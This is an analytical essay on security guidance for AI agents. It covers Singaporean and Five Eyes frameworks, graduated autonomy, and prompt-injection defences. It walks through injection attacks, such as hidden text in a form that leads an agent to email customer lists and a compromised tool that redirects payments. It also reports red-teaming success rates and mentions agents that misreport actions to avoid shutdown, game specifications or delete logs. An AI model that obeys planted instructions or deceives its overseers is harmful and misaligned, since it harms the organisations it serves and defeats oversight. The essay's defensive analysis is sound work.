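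When deploying the agent, the bank gives it a credential that works for new applications but not for existing customers' records. For the first few weeks the agent only suggests ratings, and staff who have not seen its suggestions rate the same applications. The bank compares the two sets of ratings and lets the agent open accounts once the disagreements are rare and minor.

Once the agent is in operation, staff monitor the share of companies it rates as low risk. A sudden rise could mean fraudsters have found wording that tricks it. The bank repeats its forged-application tests whenever the supplier changes the model, and keeps a manual queue so that it can switch the agent off without turning customers away.

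The addendum's control tables don't cover retirement, but the 2024 guidelines run from planning and design to end of life, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore launches comprehensive guidelines to secure AI systems* (2024). When the bank replaces the agent, it has to cancel the credential, hand over half-finished applications, and delete or archive the identity documents the agent stored.

The safeguards needed at every stage depend on the agent's level of autonomy. If the agent only drafted a rating for an employee to decide on, it could not open an account by itself, and the bank could reasonably do less testing and monitoring. The hidden instruction would still be a danger, because the employee might accept a bad rating.

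#### From consultation draft to current text

The Cyber Security Agency consulted on a draft from 22 October to 31 December 2025, and its notice of the current addendum is dated 17 June 2026. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore sent its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) the day before the deadline. In the notice, the agency thanks contributors from industry, government and international partners but does not list any changes to the draft. Organisations that had started to follow the draft would have to compare the two texts themselves. A short table of changes, with reasons, would have saved them that work and shown how far industry comments shaped the result.

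Speed is one argument for a dedicated document. Singapore went from public draft to current text in under eight months, while NIST has yet to publish a draft of its agent overlays. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NIST, which has to fit its overlays to a catalogue that binds federal agencies, whereas the Singaporean agency was writing voluntary advice.

### Proposals in the United States and in research

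The United States has no equivalent of the two Singaporean documents, but people have proposed guidance specifically for agents. One proposal is to add an agent annex to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, SP 800-218, which describes how software producers should build secure products. NIST's companion to the framework for generative AI, SP 800-218A, would be a precedent. The annex could require developers to document an agent's tools, the maximum access it can have, its stop conditions and the results of repeated tests.

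Buyers need this information and often cannot get it any other way. An annex would help less with decisions customers make after the sale. The developer of a general office agent cannot know whether a customer will connect it to a payroll system or only to a shared calendar.

Another idea is a shared governance layer for the federal government's AI agents. Each agency would register its agents in a common system, which would issue their identities, check their actions against policy and keep their logs in one format. Agencies would not have to build all this separately, and an investigator could follow a task from one department's agent to another's. But an attacker who took over the shared layer could give permissions to agents across the government, and an outage could stop all of them at once. Agencies would also still have to complete a FISMA assessment for every system that an agent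 touches, so the layer could not replace the existing framework.

Companies that sell agent inventories, identity services or monitoring tools would gain customers from either instrument, which is a reason to examine their proposals closely. But companies that sell such products don't always ask for a new framework. Microsoft sells Agent 365, a product for registering and controlling agents, and Amazon sells similar functions in its AgentCore service, yet both told NIST to extend its existing frameworks. A supplier can also profit from an existing requirement that its products already meet.

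Researchers have also proposed separate frameworks. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) starts from the agent's cycle of planning, acting, observing the result and reflecting on it. It combines risks from an existing catalogue of AI risks with ones specific to agents, and links them to controls for design, operation and audit. Before deployment, testers try the agent on a bank of scenarios covering security, privacy and fairness. During operation, software adjusts the agent's permissions, watches for unusual behaviour and can interrupt the agent, while cryptographic records show where each action came from.

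This design is attractive because an auditor could follow one risk from its identification to the evidence that a control works. Singapore's documents leave more of that to the organisation. But the design is complex, because an operator has to build and maintain the scenarios, the monitoring and the cryptographic records. A small public body like those in the Irish guidance would struggle to do so without buying a product.

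### How much of this is new

Defenders of existing frameworks reply that most of the controls in these documents are familiar. To test this claim, the table below classifies Singapore's main recommendations as old, adapted or new. A control is old if a security team could apply it to an agent almost unchanged, adapted if the idea is established but the team would have to apply it differently, and new if it would make little sense without an agent.

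| Control | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run the system in a restricted environment | Old | Teams already isolate software they do not trust |
| Make tools accept only strictly formatted inputs | Old | This is ordinary input checking |
| Expand use gradually | Old | Phased release is common for any risky system |
| Keep a way to take the system offline | Old | Contingency plans already require one |
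| Limit access to what the task needs | Adapted | Access has to change with each task |
| Link each agent's identity to a person or department | Adapted | Service accounts have owners, but rarely act on goals |
| Require approval for irreversible actions | Adapted | The model, not a fixed process, decides when such an action comes up |
| Test before release | Adapted | Testers need many runs and whole workflows |
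| Map the workflow for points of attack | Adapted | The routes are not fixed in advance |
| Have the agent check its plan against its instructions | New | Ordinary software does not write its own plan |
| Test how several agents behave together | New | Agents can pass on each other's errors and instructions in free text |

Some of these labels are debatable. For example, someone could call multi-agent testing an adaptation of the tests engineers run on connected systems, which would leave one new control out of eleven. Either way, the defenders are right that few of the controls are new.

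The new controls are also weaker than some older ones. When an agent checks its own plan, the model that wrote the plan also checks it, so an attacker who has misled the model once may mislead it again. The onboarding bank gets more protection from a much older kind of control, a sanctions check that the model cannot alter.

The adapted controls are a better argument for agent-specific guidance. A team that tested an agent only once, or mapped only its usual route, could claim to have followed established practice and still miss the main danger. Guidance therefore has to state how practice changes for agents, but it could do so in an overlay or a separate document, and the table gives no reason to prefer either.

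Singapore's own documents are less separate than their titles imply. The Cyber Security Agency wants owners to read its addendum alongside the 2024 guidelines and their companion guide, and Rahmat Lim & Partners describes IMDA's framework as building on a general AI framework from 2020. A bank following all of this advice would need five documents from two agencies. If it read only the two about agents, it would have a good method for judging what its onboarding agent could do, but it could easily overlook a credential that still worked after the agent was no longer in use.

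## The view that agents should be kept to low-risk tasks for now

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in four other countries advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also advise never granting agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies would manage agents within existing security frameworks, so they disagree with keener adopters about how much to use agents.

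The agencies' main reason is that nobody can yet reliably measure how secure an agent is. They report that small changes in wording can alter an evaluation's result, that results vary between scenarios, and that tests only partly reproduce real conditions. An agent may also change its behaviour during an evaluation. They conclude that weak evaluation methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Knowledge of attacks is also incomplete, because the best-known public catalogues of AI threats focus on language models and may miss attacks that work only on agents.

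An operator that cannot estimate how often an agent will fail can still limit the harm from a failure. Staff can re-sort public enquiries that an agent has filed under the wrong topic, but a fault in an agent that controls a water treatment plant may make people ill before anyone finds it. The agencies therefore want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They add that some repetitive work needs no agent, because the organisation could simplify the process or stop doing the work.

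### Five classes of risk

The agencies divide the risks of agents into five classes and illustrate each with a hypothetical scenario. The scenarios describe what could go wrong but don't measure how often it happens.

*Privilege risks* come from an agent's access. The more systems it can reach, the more damage a mistake or an attacker can do through it.

*Design and configuration risks* come from choices people make before the agent starts work. In the agencies' example, an organisation connects a customer support agent to another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing what that component can do. The system checks permissions at start-up and reuses the result, so an attacker who takes over the component can reach account-management functions that should require a new check each time. Because the support agent is poorly isolated from other agents, the attacker then moves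 on to those that handle billing and refunds.

*Behaviour risks* arise when an agent acts in ways its developers did not expect, or when somebody manipulates it. In one example, an organisation gives an agent that installs software patches write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks it to patch every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and investigators lose records they may need. The agencies also count deception as a behaviour risk, such as when an agent misreports its actions to avoid being shut down.

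*Structural risks* come from the connections between agents, tools and data, so a failure may have no single bug as its cause. For example, a small flaw in how agents hand over tasks can make them replan repeatedly until they overload the system. Some components then fail, and agents invent the missing results, which other agents accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, whose output passes harmful instructions to the others.

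*Accountability risks* make it hard to establish afterwards why something happened. When several agents help approve a payment, the record is scattered, very long and repetitive, so investigators can have too much data and still lack the entry they need.

The classes overlap. The agencies use the patching agent as an example of a behaviour risk, but it is also a privilege problem, because narrower write access would have protected the logs. The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask about an agent than as a way to sort incidents.

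#### The procurement agent, step by step

In the agencies' procurement scenario, their example of a confused deputy, the organisation gives the agent broad access at the outset to avoid delays. Staff review those permissions only at launch.

Over time, other agents come to depend on the procurement agent's output, even if nobody decides they should. For example, an agent that schedules payments might treat the procurement agent's approval as sufficient and check nothing itself.

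The attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the procurement agent's workflow, such as a currency converter. The converter cannot make payments, but it returns its output to an agent that can. The attacker uses that output to send the agent a carefully worded message, perhaps claiming that a supplier has changed banks and asking the agent to update the contract and pay an overdue invoice.

The procurement agent changes the contract and approves the payment with its own credential. The finance system receives a valid request from an authorised account, so it raises no alert. The scheduling agent sends the money because procurement has approved it, and the logs look normal.

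The organisation could have broken this sequence by giving the agent access to contracts or payments but not both, by having software check permissions at each request, or by requiring a person to approve any change to a supplier's bank details. Human approval would probably have helped most, because it works even if nobody has noticed the compromised tool, as long as the approver phones the supplier on a number already on file.

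### Measures for each stage

The agencies recommend more than 100 practices, grouped by stage, and name an audience for each stage. Developers build agents, vendors supply them and operators run them, though an organisation with an in-house agent may be all three.

The *design* measures are mainly for developers, but the agencies suggest that vendors and operators also consult them when choosing an agent. Developers should rank the instructions an agent receives by priority, and build in points where people can watch, interrupt, approve or undo its work. They should also prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. The agencies also recommend separating agents by function and strictly limiting what passes between them. For example, a developer could split the procurement agent into one that reads suppliers' messages and one that pays, and let the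 first send the second only an invoice number and an amount.

The agencies' development measures for developers and vendors include testing agents in simulated environments, at different levels of autonomy, and with and without other agents present. Testers should look for specification gaming, in which an agent meets its goal as written but defeats the purpose. Agents should use only approved tools and versions, and should not be able to change their own privileges. The agencies also want plain, standardised tool descriptions, because agents choose persuasively described tools more often.

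The development chapter also contains an approval scheme. Several agents must agree before a moderate-stakes action, and a person must also approve high-stakes ones. The scheme seems out of place in this chapter because the operator has to decide which actions are moderate or high stakes. A vendor cannot know whether a $5,000 payment is routine or alarming for a particular customer. An operator who read only the chapters addressed to operators would miss the scheme.

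*Deployment* measures are for vendors and operators, though developers need to make sure their products support them. Before launch, operators should work out how someone might attack the agent, rehearse their response and decide who is legally accountable for it. The agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Operators should also enforce hard limits that the agent cannot override, and isolate it from systems it does not need. Denying agents write access to logs, which is one of these measures, would have stopped the patching agent from deleting the firewall records.

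Under the operation measures, vendors and operators should monitor tool calls and memory as well as final outputs, and look for differences between what an agent reports and what it does. They should require a person's approval for actions such as resetting systems and deleting critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Credentials for powerful actions should be issued only when needed, and software should interrupt tasks that run too long.

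The agencies do not rank these practices or report test results for any of them. Some, such as network isolation and short-lived credentials, have a long record in ordinary security. Others are closer to research, such as interpretability tools, which try to explain a model's output from its internal workings, and scores for how far to trust each agent. A local council with three security staff cannot do everything on the list, and would get more from ten practices ranked by importance.

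### Graduated autonomy

*Graduated autonomy* means giving an agent more independence in steps, while people keep overseeing it and learn how it behaves. The operator continuously evaluates the agent and uses the results to decide whether to expand or reduce its access.

The procurement agent might start by drafting orders for staff to send. If the drafts were good, it could itself send orders of up to $500 to existing suppliers. Later the organisation might raise the limit to $50,000, while still requiring approval for new suppliers.

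The agencies do not specify how much evidence should justify each step, but after 300 orders without an error, the operator can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At that error rate, if an error can cost no more than the value of the order, a $500 limit on each order keeps the average loss below $5 per order.

At the same error rate, a $50,000 limit would allow an average loss of up to $500 per order. To bring that back to $5, the operator needs evidence that the error rate is below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 orders without an error. An organisation that places 100 orders a day could gather the evidence for the $500 limit in three days, but would need 300 days for the $50,000 limit. Even then, the record would be weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker, unlike an ordinary supplier, searches for the rare message that fools the agent.

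As for when to take autonomy away, the agencies recommend rolling it back in response to failures, and having software restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. They set no thresholds, so an operator has to choose its own. For the procurement agent, sensible triggers would include:

- a payment to an account that nobody had approved
- an attempt to use a forbidden tool, even if the software blocked it
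- a sharp rise in the share of orders that staff have to correct
- an action that staff cannot explain from the logs
- a new model version or a new tool

The blocked attempt belongs on the list because it is a sign that the model has gone wrong, even though it caused no harm. The restriction should take effect before anyone meets to discuss it, since the agent could place many more orders in the meantime. A rollback also needs people who can take over the work. If an organisation has disbanded its purchasing team, orders will pile up when it reduces the agent's autonomy.

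US Army Cyber Command follows a similar method. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), a task force set up in April trains agents for roles such as network analyst and runs them in a sandbox. People check and retrain the agents, then gradually let them into the Army's network. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said it reduces the guardrails incrementally and that none of its agents had strayed. He did not say what an agent must achieve before the command reduces its guardrails. The Army's network is hardly a low-risk setting, so the command has adopted the agencies' method but not their limit to low-risk tasks.

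### What counts as low-risk

The agencies never define "low-risk". They come closest when they advise operators to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they offer no scale or cut-off. One organisation could therefore rate an agent that answers suppliers' emails as low-risk because it makes no payments, while another could rate it as high-risk because the emails contain confidential prices.

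Their own scenarios show how misleading the label "low-risk" can be. The tool that let the attacker into the procurement system was low-risk, and installing patches is a routine job, but in both cases the danger came from the access that went with the task. It would be better to judge an agent by the worst it could do with its credentials and connections, whatever its job description, which would make the patching agent high-risk from the first day.

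The guidance is also unclear about whether low-risk work is a limit or a starting point. In their introduction the agencies confine agents to low-risk tasks, but in their conclusion they recommend deploying agents incrementally, beginning with such tasks. They also give advice on high-stakes approvals, which organisations would not need if they followed the introduction. Including that advice is realistic, since the agencies acknowledge that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, but cautious and ambitious operators can each find support in the same document. In a launch notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asked organisations both to deploy incrementally and to limit agents to low-risk tasks. By 24 July it had moved towards treating low-risk work as a starting point, recommending that organisations begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges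 and operational scope" (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026; issued 21 July, modified 10 September), keeps the instruction to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It replaces the May text's advice to adopt agents "with security in mind" with advice to do so "cautiously by carefully assessing" their use, which changes the tone more than the substance. Its table of contents also has no entry for the appendix of security prerequisites or for the section on future risks, where the agencies were frankest about weak evaluation methods.

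Canada's AI safety institute has since published guidance on containing agents. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*, organisations can adapt the guidance to their own level of risk. That flexibility is practical, but it again leaves each organisation to judge how much risk is acceptable.

### Agents already in government use

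Parts of the US government are adopting agents quickly, and the clearest figures come from defence. The Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models, in December 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reported that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September, about 500,000 of them heavily. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure, also from a senior official. Both figures count portal users, many of whom may never have built an agent.

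Harper cites an official's statement from earlier in the year that staff had created 100,000 agents. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, puts the total at more than half a million, including 40,000 created in the first week. Google supplies the software that staff use to build the agents, so it has an interest in reporting a large number. Neither total separates agents that can alter records from those that only answer questions, so even half a million agents could comply with the low-risk rule.

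Other reports are harder to reconcile with this view. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that nearly 200 agentic bots already run autonomously at the agency. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that few people would call non-sensitive, even if a commander makes the final choice. The department also plans to put leading commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

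Official policy encourages this growth. The Pentagon has a task force to speed up adoption, which *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) profiled in July. The National Security Agency, which co-wrote the joint guidance, is part of the Defense Department. The same department may therefore advise military employees to restrict agents and encourage them to build agents.

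Staff shortages are making this advice harder for civilian agencies to follow. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop. Rojas wants agents to do the work and report back, but with minimal privileges. He would let them run alone only where the agency had analysed its networks and had a strong risk management framework. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop.

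Rojas keeps the agencies' advice to limit agents' access but drops the advice that needs staff to carry it out. A defender of restraint would answer that an organisation with too few staff to supervise an agent should not give it work that needs supervision. This position is consistent, but it sends the work back to the same overstretched staff.

### The security cost of waiting

The main reply to the low-risk rule is that attackers will not follow it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) describes how the group Storm-0940 used an agentic framework called ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. People picked the targets and oversaw the operation, but the framework linked steps such as testing passwords and exploring compromised networks. In some cases the attack went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to cloud systems in under three hours,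 so a company whose analysts review alerts the next morning would respond far too late.

Other official warnings also support caution. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) says that attackers may use AI to develop working exploits within hours. In June the leaders of the five countries' cyber agencies urged decision-makers to strengthen their defences immediately, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the appeal to Canadian organisations. Kevin Walsh of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, said in GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* that defenders will have to respond as fast as attackers do and use the same tools. He also said that deciding on the guardrails is critical.

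The Australian agency accepts part of this argument. In July it encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for cyber defence, and GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports the agency's view that agents can help them respond to more sophisticated threats. According to Digital Watch's *Australia’s ASD outlines AI opportunities and risks in cyber defence*, the agency's guidance suggests uses such as detecting unusual behaviour and sorting incidents by urgency, but calls for sandboxing and strong human oversight of agents.

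Storm-0940's speed is good evidence that defenders need to act faster, but weaker evidence that they need agents. The Canadian agency's recommendations are mostly familiar, including stronger sign-in checks, quick patching, limited access and deciding in advance who may isolate an account. A simple rule, with no AI, can lock an account after a suspicious sign-in. An agent is more useful when the response takes judgement, as in tracing an intruder across several systems.

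Keeping agents to low-risk tasks also delays the evidence that would justify giving them riskier ones. The agencies want evaluation methods to mature first, but operators will learn little about how an agent behaves with access to critical systems by using one that only sorts enquiries. Sandboxes can supply some of that evidence, though the agencies doubt that tests reproduce real conditions.

The two sides conflict most directly over agents that defend networks, because an agent needs considerable power to stop an intruder. One compromise is to limit the agent to actions that staff can easily undo. For example, an organisation could let an agent suspend up to five accounts for an hour each, and require a person to approve anything further. A mistaken suspension would last only an hour, and an attacker who tricked the agent could not use it to lock everyone out. Whether this complies with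 the agencies' advice depends on the meaning of "low-risk", which they did not define. An operator who judged risk by what staff could undo would allow it, but one who treated any power over a critical system as high-risk would not.

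## Whether an agent can be protected from hostile instructions

An agent that defends a network needs limits on its power partly because an attacker might trick it. The more reliably this can be prevented, the further an operator can safely relax those limits. Developers can train the model to ignore hostile text and add filters that look for it. Operators can also use ordinary software to restrict what the agent does if hostile text gets through, and only these restrictions hold regardless of what the model outputs.

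### How a document becomes a command

Older software had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a box meant for a surname, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's own command to the database separately from the text the user typed, so that the database treats that text only as data.

Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and calculates the next token from the whole sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the operator's instructions priority over anything in a document, but this priority is a learned tendency that some wording can overcome. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the 2026 request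 for information, describes agent hijacking as the latest form of an old security problem, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

A stricter format would not fully solve the problem, because people often want agents to act on what a document says. If an employee asks an agent to handle the requests in a customer's email, the agent has to follow some of the email's instructions and ignore others, and the right choice depends on what the employee meant.

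Suppose a fraudster sends the utility company from the earlier example a change-of-address form containing a paragraph in white text, which nobody sees on the screen. The paragraph imitates a notice from the company's IT department and contains instructions for whoever processes the form to email a list of recent customers to an outside address.

An employee asks the agent to process the form. The mailbox tool fetches it, and the scaffolding software adds all the form's text, including the hidden paragraph, to the model's input. The model treats the notice as part of the job and outputs calls to look up recent customers and then email the list. The software checks that the agent may use both tools and runs them under the agent's own credential. The agent then changes the address, as the employee wanted, and reports that the job is done.

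The employee may read only the agent's final message. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that tool logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so an attack stays hidden if the agent's last reply gives no sign of it. In one of their test scenarios, planted text tells an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

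The fraudster also doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows the instructions in it.

### The 2025 hijacking tests

In January 2025 CAISI published tests of agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to these attacks. The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates tools for office work, travel, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario the agent was given an ordinary task and came across planted instructions to do something harmful. The attack succeeded if the agent completed the harmful task.

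The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model, using some of the office tasks and setting aside others for testing. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% rate was mostly due to outdated attacks.

The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, which suggests that a real attacker could succeed without knowing much about the agent's surroundings.

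CAISI added new harmful tasks to AgentDojo, such as running a program from an untrusted website and sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. It then looked at five tasks separately. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but an operator who saw only that figure would miss how widely the tasks differed in success rate and potential harm. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was easy and very damaging. Getting it to steal files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand worked less often, though a single success could be disastrous.

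### Results for newer models

Newer models resist hostile instructions much better, but none tested in public competition has resisted every attack. In a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, with a $40,000 prize pool, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes, or about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the reverse.

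Contestants had advantages that most criminals lack. They could read the agent's conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action they had to trigger. But they could plant text in only one place and could not respond to what the agent did next. Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit for single-step attacks like these. Several of the researchers work for companies whose models were in the contest, although the US and UK government institutes also took part.

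Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from the contestants' most transferable attacks, and developers publish their scores on it. Anthropic reports that the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks.

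PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers more recent models and uses longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | PromptArmor, attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 33.3% |
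| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.4% |

PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits from alarming results. Its margins of error, about four percentage points either way for Opus 5 and Astra, are too wide to show which of the two is safer. But the differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be noise. Attacks succeeded 91.4% of the time against Grok 4.5. An operator can therefore greatly reduce its risk by choosing a safer model.

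Scores like these also go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Opus 5 had a Gray Swan score of 2.0% within 15 attempts. By September, after Gray Swan had added hundreds of new attacks, its score had risen to 4.8%. Other changes to the test may explain some of the increase.

A stronger attacker makes a much bigger difference. Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from its failures. Anthropic reports that in coding tasks, an older version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 on 2.68% of attempts, while a newer version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded on 90.93%. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios that it then attacked and had 200 attempts at each. That is a fair reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast, but the jump closely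 resembles the one CAISI found in January 2025 with a model several generations older.

### Why low rates still matter

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts would raise it back to about 63%.

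Real attempts are not fully independent, so the formula tends to overstate the danger to any one target. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of working, success would have been almost certain. Some scenarios are probably easy to break and others very hard, so repeating attacks on the hard ones achieves little. For example, if each attempt had a 2% chance of success against half of all agents and no chance against the rest, the average would still be 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen agent would succeed only about 43% of the time.

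VentureBeat reported the same pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. An agent's risk therefore depends on where it works as well as on which model it uses.

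This correction should give little reassurance to an operator with many agents. If a fraudster sends one form to 10,000 agents and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is ten, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Repeated attempts on one company may alert its security staff, but a single email to each of 10,000 companies probably won't.

### Training and filters

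Developers get much of the improvement by training models against automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes one that OpenAI built. GPT-Red earns a reward when it gets another model to follow planted text, and the defending models earn one for resisting and finishing their original job. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. It found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios in a copy of the Gray Swan contest, compared with 13% for human contestants. It also got an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

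OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer. This matters because a model can look secure simply by refusing more work. After training, Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the hostile text comes from the user. But Gray Swan's indirect attacks succeeded against the same model 27.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tests differ in kind, but they do suggest that resistance to a familiar attacker carries over only partly to an unfamiliar one.

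Filters are a second layer of defense. Anthropic runs "probes" that inspect what a tool returns, such as the text of an email, before the model acts on it. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call before it runs. An attack then has to get past both. In browser tasks, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without these safeguards and none succeeded with them.

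That result is impressive, but Anthropic reused text that attackers had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. An attacker who designed text to get past auto mode might succeed more often. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

In the harder coding test, filtering with probes cut the newer Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%. But Shade still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once in 200 attempts, compared with 38 without the probes. The filter made attacks much less efficient, but a persistent attacker could still succeed in nearly every scenario.

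Safeguards can also interfere with each other. A separate classifier, meant to stop people using Fable 5.1 for hacking, sent about 64% of the requests in this test to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, but the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself may have been milder, since the classifier had not flagged them. Users also get the weaker model when the classifier flags legitimate work.

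### Enforcement outside the model

Training and filters share a weakness because both depend on a model judging the attacker's text correctly. A fixed rule in ordinary software doesn't require that judgement. The utility company could have stopped its fraudster in three places, even if the model had obeyed the hidden paragraph completely.

*Fixed tool permissions*, like the per-request access that an overlay could add to AC-6, would make the lookup tool reject a call for a list of recent customers. These permissions require credentials limited to a single job, which many identity systems do not issue.

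*Separation of untrusted data* would split an agent in two. If a developer split the procurement agent this way, the part that reads the form would have no tools and would pass only the account number and new address to the other part, leaving no field for the paragraph about customer lists. The address field could still carry hostile text, so the software should check it against a list of real addresses.

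*Restricted outbound connections* would let the agent email only the address already on the customer's account. Web access needs a similar limit, because an agent can leak data just by opening a page. An attacker gets the agent to add stolen information to the end of a web address, where whoever runs the site can read it. ChatGPT checks for this kind of transfer and either asks the user to confirm it or blocks it, according to Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*. Blocking is safer, since a user who trusts the agent may confirm without looking.

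*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that separates the user's instructions from untrusted text. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any step that breaks a policy, such as sending a private file to an address found in an email. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for a system with no defence.

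Many businesses would accept that loss for an agent that handles payments. However, the figure may be too favorable, because AgentDojo's tasks are short and tidy, and somebody has to write a policy for every tool. CaMeL prevents only changes to the plan. Like least privilege, it does not stop a fraudster who submits a false address.

Strict limits hamper an agent with a broad job much more. A research assistant that has to read any website, search the user's files and send messages cannot work within the billing agent's limits. Its operator could prevent it from doing all three in the same session, or cut off its access to private files once it has opened an unfamiliar page. Both measures would annoy users. An operator who rejects both is relying on the model to resist hostile instructions, and should choose the agent's powers with that in mind.

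People can also test fixed rules conclusively. The utility company can replace the model with a simple script that outputs the worst tool calls anyone can think of, such as exporting every customer record or emailing a stranger. If the software blocks a call once, it will block the same call every time unless someone changes the rule. No test of a model gives that assurance. The rules can still contain mistakes or miss a harmful action that nobody thought of, and the script will reveal these problems only if it includes a call that triggers them.

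### What governments ask for, and what would count as proof

Government guidance generally supports this approach but does not require it. The hard limits in the five countries' joint guidance and IMDA's restrictions on inputs and servers are advisory. US federal agencies have firmer obligations under SP 800-53, which includes controls on the flow of information within and between systems (AC-4) and on communications across a system's boundary (SC-7). An assessor could reasonably use AC-4 to ask whether text from a customer's email can influence a tool that sends data out. Until NIST publishes its agent overlays, each agency has to decide whether to read AC-4 that way.

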